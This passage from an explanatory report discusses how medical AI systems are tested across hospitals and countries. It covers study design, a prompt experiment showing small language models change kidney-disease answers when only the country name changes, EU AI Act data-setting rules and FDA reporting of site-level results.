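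Adding a site usually costs more than adding a case. Fifty cases are too few to judge performance at any one site, so a hospital that wants to know how a system performs on its own patients still needs a large local test. Extra sites help most when sites differ a lot and the goal is to predict performance somewhere new.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once an evaluator has established that a gap between two sites is real, they can look for its cause. Sites usually differ in several ways, so the evaluator needs to change one thing and hold everything else constant. Photographing the same patients with both sites' cameras isolates the effect of the camera, and having the same doctors label both sites' images removes differences in labelling.

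Comparing two measures can also help identify the cause of a difference. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray model with one cut-off for everyone, its specificity for healthy X-rays differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. This suggests that the cause is the cut-off, which is much easier to change than the model.

Testing one change at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. Take an invented system with these results:

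| | City patients | Rural patients |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | 95% | 92% |
| Old machine | 93% | 80% |

Changing only the machine lowers the score by 2 points and changing only the patients lowers it by 3, but changing both lowers it by 15. An evaluator who tested the two changes separately would expect a combined drop of about 5 points. Testing all four combinations of machine and patients reveals the other 10.

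### The same patients in 26 countries

An evaluator testing a language model can change a patient's country and keep every other detail the same. *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) did this with data on 284 adults from a rural district of Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early-stage chronic kidney disease. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, received a short list of facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and anaemia, and output 1 for disease or 0 for no disease.

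Munira and Kabir kept the 156 people (65 with the disease and 91 without) whom both models had classified correctly when the prompt named Bangladesh. They then replaced "Bangladesh" with each of 25 other countries and changed nothing else.

| Country in the prompt | Qwen3: cases found, of 65 | Mistral: cases found, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, India, United States | 65 | 65 |
| France, Sri Lanka | 57 | 65 |
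| Afghanistan | 51 | 65 |
| Norway | 50 | 65 |
| Iceland | 50 | 63 |

Qwen3 cleared all 91 healthy people regardless of the country. Mistral did the same, except with the United Arab Emirates, when it wrongly flagged 20 of them.

Qwen3's answers don't follow the disease's actual frequency in each country, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. It found fewer cases when the prompt named Norway or Iceland, where kidney disease is rarer, but also when the prompt named Tonga or Mauritius, where the disease is relatively common. Munira and Kabir conclude that the country's name affects the models in ways unrelated to medicine. The design supports this well, because no difference between patients can explain the changes.

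The size of the effect is much less certain. With 65 patients, a detection rate of 77% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers also included only patients who started with a correct answer, so changing the country could only make the results worse. Some of the 47 people with the disease whom they left out might have been correctly identified under another country's name. The drop from 65 to 50 therefore does not measure how much accuracy would fall among all patients.

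The same choice weakens the significance tests. Munira and Kabir used McNemar's test, which uses only the patients whose result changed and checks whether more changed in one direction than the other. Here every change had to go the same way, so any six changes were enough for a significant result. They also ran a test for each country and mention no correction for multiple comparisons, but a correction wouldn't solve this problem.

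Repeating the experiment with all 284 people would allow changes in both directions. Changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the facts, would also show how many answers any small edit would alter. Seven of the countries changed none of Qwen3's answers, so random variation between runs is probably not the main cause. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, which might react less to a country's name or not at all.

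### Which sites get tested

All these calculations treat the tested sites as a fair sample of the places where people will use the system. In practice, developers test where they have partners, digital records and staff with time to help. Suppose 20 of 100 clinics are like this and the system is right 92% of the time there, but only 84% of the time in the other 80. Testing the 20 well-equipped clinics gives 92%, while the true average is

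0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 84% = 85.6%.

More patients from the same 20 clinics would only make the wrong answer look more precise. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes this point about trials at several sites. The results can be correct for the participating sites without showing how much those sites differ from the rest.

Sites can also opt out of a test. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) notes that participation in most such trials is voluntary and that many sites decline. To compensate, researchers can divide all eligible sites into groups, such as rural public clinics and urban private ones, draw some at random from each, and replace any site that declines with another from the same group. This works only if they know in advance which features affect the results, and data on those features rarely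 exist for every site. Sites that decline may also differ from their replacements in ways nobody recorded, so it helps to publish how many declined and why.

When an evaluator can test only a few sites, a random draw may miss an important kind of clinic. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) gives a mathematical argument for choosing sites deliberately. The evaluator measures how different each pair of sites is, then picks the k sites to test that minimize the total difference between every site and the tested site most similar to it.

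An evaluator might have money to test only two of five clinics, whose internet speeds are 2, 3, 4, 20 and 22 megabits per second. If the evaluator tests the clinics with speeds of 3 and 20, the differences in speed between each clinic and the nearest tested one add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. Testing the two fastest, which might be the easiest to work with, gives 18 + 17 + 16 + 0 + 0 = 51, because neither resembles the three slow clinics. A real application would combine several features, and the quality of the choice would depend on how well the evaluator judged which of them matter. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) likewise judges a set of sites by how well its results would guide decisions at all sites, including the untested ones.

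### Why a country is often a poor unit

Evaluators often report results by country, which makes sense when the right answer depends on national law or guidelines, such as a vaccination schedule. For most other purposes, a country is too varied to treat as one place, as Datta's example of Delhi and Sonipat illustrates. Similarly, Penda's urban private clinics can't represent all of Kenya.

Testing one site per country makes it impossible to separate the effect of the country from that of the site. A system might score 90% at a hospital in Ghana and 82% at one in Kenya, but two hospitals within Kenya might differ just as much. An evaluator needs several sites in each country to find out. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes HIV models tested by leaving out one country at a time, with data from treatment programmes in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi. This is a harder test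 than leaving out one clinic, but it yields only three results, and the programmes may differ in many ways besides location.

Grouping sites by country is often less useful than grouping them by features that could affect the system, such as the type of machine, the patients' language, how common the disease is and whether a specialist is available. For a rural clinic in Malawi, results from a similar clinic in Uganda could be more informative than those from a private hospital in Malawi's capital.

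## What the law requires about the place of use

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the developers of some systems to consider where people will use them. The Act refers to the setting rather than the country, so testing once in each member state may be too much in some cases and too little in others. The duty doesn't apply yet, and it is still unclear how much evidence will satisfy it.

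### Data that reflect the setting

Under the current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training, validation and testing data for a "high-risk" system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take into account what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. For a system that doesn't learn from data, these requirements apply only to the testing data.

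Article 10(4) governs data, so it sets no minimum score, though Article 15 separately requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 10(4) also does not require the data to come from the place of use, so records from a similar hospital elsewhere might satisfy it.

The duty also applies only as far as the system's intended purpose requires. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, defines that purpose. A provider could limit its product to hospitals with one type of scanner, much as Waymo limits its cars to certain roads, and would then need no data from other hospitals. This is reasonable if buyers read and respect the limits.

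Under Article 42(1), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. An authority that disagrees would have to show why. The presumption doesn't cover the other rules on data or those on accuracy, so a system could benefit from it and still perform too badly to be sold legally.

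The shortcut is nearly circular, since data that reflect a setting have almost by definition taken it into account. Whether it applies depends on how closely data must match a setting to "reflect" it, and neither article gives a measure. The Act's explanatory text on this point, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, repeats the phrase without defining it.

### Which systems, who checks them and when

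The EU AI Act covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

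Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance. Most medical software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* explains that the AI check for medical devices follows the procedures of device law, so a company doesn't need a separate assessment. National authorities can also investigate a product after it goes on sale.

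The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

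The Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Parliament and the Council of member states agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully covered, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Commission may still exempt them from individual duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that a pending revision of device law could change the overlap between the two laws again.

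### A triage tool sold in another member state

Suppose a company builds software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It trains and tests the software on records from Dutch hospitals and then wants to sell it in Portugal. The Act doesn't define its four kinds of setting, but one reasonable reading is:

| Kind of setting | Possible difference in Portugal | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|---|
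| Geographical | Another mix of ages and illnesses | A comparison of patients in the two countries |
| Contextual | More patients arrive without first seeing a family doctor, so fewer are urgent | Separate scores for each level of urgency |
| Behavioural | Nurses write notes in Portuguese, with local abbreviations | A test on the original notes, without translation |
| Functional | Staff let the software set the order of the queue, where Dutch nurses used it as a second opinion | A supervised trial with Portuguese staff |

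The most useful evidence would come from testing the software on records from several Portuguese hospitals, with a separate score for each. The company could also run the software on arriving patients without showing staff the results. This would reveal problems that can be missed in old records, such as a blood-pressure reading that nurses enter only after the patient has left the queue.

Even with a good result, the company might not qualify for the presumption in Article 42(1), which covers systems "trained and tested" on data reflecting the setting. It would have tested the software in Portugal but trained it on Dutch records. It could retrain the software with some Portuguese records, or argue that the Dutch records already reflect Portuguese conditions. It could also show directly that its data satisfy Article 10(4), without relying on the presumption.

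Suppose the software catches 92% of urgent patients in the Netherlands and 88% of 400 urgent patients in Portugal. Given the margin of error, the true Portuguese figure is between about 85% and 91%, so the software probably performs worse there. The Act contains no rule for deciding whether that difference is acceptable, how many hospitals the company should have tested it in or whether hospitals in Lisbon can stand in for a rural one, so two notified bodies could reasonably disagree.

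Once software is approved in one EU member state, the company can sell it in all of them. The CE mark shows that the software meets EU rules, but not that anyone has tested it in Portugal. To find out, a Portuguese hospital would have to ask the company for its results by site.

It is also not entirely clear when the duties start for this example. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 for most medical devices that contain AI, but the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, for which the duties start in December 2027. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

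### Standards that are still unfinished

EU laws often state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these bodies, notes that Article 10 leaves much of its detail to them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it.

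The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) called for a standard on the quality of data sets by 31 August 2025, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The draft, prEN 18284, was still changing in February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July.

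The draft defines ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is. That would help the triage company describe its Dutch records, but it might not help anyone decide whether those records are close enough to Portuguese ones. The chair of the responsible working group outlined an earlier version in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The main headings of that version covered governance, raw data, labels, release, maintenance and the use of data sets, but none named the setting of use. The final text may deal with the setting under one of those headings.

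Davenport also said the group was not writing a standard for another paragraph of Article 10, on sensitive personal data, partly because a phrase such as "strictly necessary" is hard to standardise. "Reflecting" a setting presents a similar problem, because how closely the data must match the setting depends on the task. Software that reads nurses' notes may need much more local data than software that measures a bone.

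One related standard, EN 18286, is finished. It covers a provider's internal procedures for managing quality, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. A draft had failed its first vote and drawn 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, so the data standard could also take a while. Good procedures make a company more likely to look for differences between hospitals, but they don't establish how much difference is acceptable.

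### Foreign data and missing results in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under the same law as other medical devices. For the highest-risk devices, a federal regulation (21 CFR 814.15) allows a company to rely entirely on foreign clinical data if the data apply to the US population and US medical practice, competent investigators ran the studies, and the FDA can verify the data. Companies bring most AI devices to market by an easier route, showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

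In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report an AI device's performance by subgroup, including by clinical site and equipment. It also warned that foreign data can introduce bias if patients or medical practice differ from those in the US. The guidance refers to a country, while the European rule refers to a setting, but neither specifies how similar the place where the data was collected must be to the place of use. The US guidance also does little to protect a rural clinic from software that a company tested only in large American cities.

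The FDA's public summaries often leave out how devices perform at different sites. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices that the agency had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them (72%), the summaries reported no test at more than one site. Only 17 of the 130 summaries reported that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

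A later and much larger study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study in the summaries of 505. Of those 505, 145 (29%) gave results by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups. A company can report both from a single hospital, so these figures don't show how many devices were tested in several places.

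Companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, so both studies measure public reporting better than they measure testing. A hospital choosing a product still can't compare itself with test sites it knows nothing about.

### Whether the law should require local tests

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The chest X-ray network that found only one of 121 cases of fluid at Stanford supports their argument, since a fairly small local test would have exposed the problem. Software updates and new equipment are reasons to repeat such tests.

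The law should not necessarily require a full test everywhere. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said while in office that no US health system seemed capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use. If he was right, requiring every hospital to do this would mostly produce paperwork or keep the software out of poorer hospitals.

Device makers object more generally to the cost and delay of compliance. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* favours a single route to compliance instead of parallel duties under the AI Act and device law. A company could support a single route and still accept local testing, but separate tests in 27 member states would add to the compliance burden.

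Small countries would bear more of that burden, because the number of patients a test needs hardly depends on a country's population. Germany has roughly 150 times as many inhabitants as Malta, so the same test costs about 150 times as much per inhabitant in Malta, and a company might reasonably decide not to sell there.

Such a delay can leave patients worse off. Waiting a year for a local test does little harm at a clinic with a specialist on site, but if nobody reads the eye photographs for weeks, an imperfect tool may be better than the current service. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what happens without the tool, how serious its mistakes are and whether staff would notice them. A hospital could also start with a trial period in which staff check every result, which would provide the local data.

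### Using another country's results

Regulators can avoid some repeated tests by recognising each other's decisions. EU countries already do this for CE-marked products, and Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. In May 2024, Britain's medicines and devices regulator proposed a shorter route to market for devices already approved in Australia, Canada, the EU or the United States. Recognition saves time, but it would give a British hospital no new evidence of how a device performs on its own patients.

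*Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*, international guidance for drug regulators from 1998, allows a regulator that doubts whether foreign results apply to request a "bridging study". This smaller local study checks the doubtful point without repeating all the trials. Similarly, Portugal could accept the Dutch evidence on the triage tool's use of heart-rate readings and require a new test only for Portuguese notes.

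Results from earlier sites could help a regulator decide when a bridging test is worth the money. Suppose a tool's sensitivity averages 92% across many hospitals abroad and a country wants at least 85%. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about 95% of similar hospitals should fall between

92% ± 1.96 × 2 ≈ 88% and 96%,

and a local test would probably add little. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the lower end is about 80%, and the country has good reason to test first.

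This range is a prediction interval, so it is reliable only if it is based on results from many similar hospitals. Regulators would therefore need to share each site's results and describe its patients, equipment, language and staffing, little of which appears in an approval certificate.
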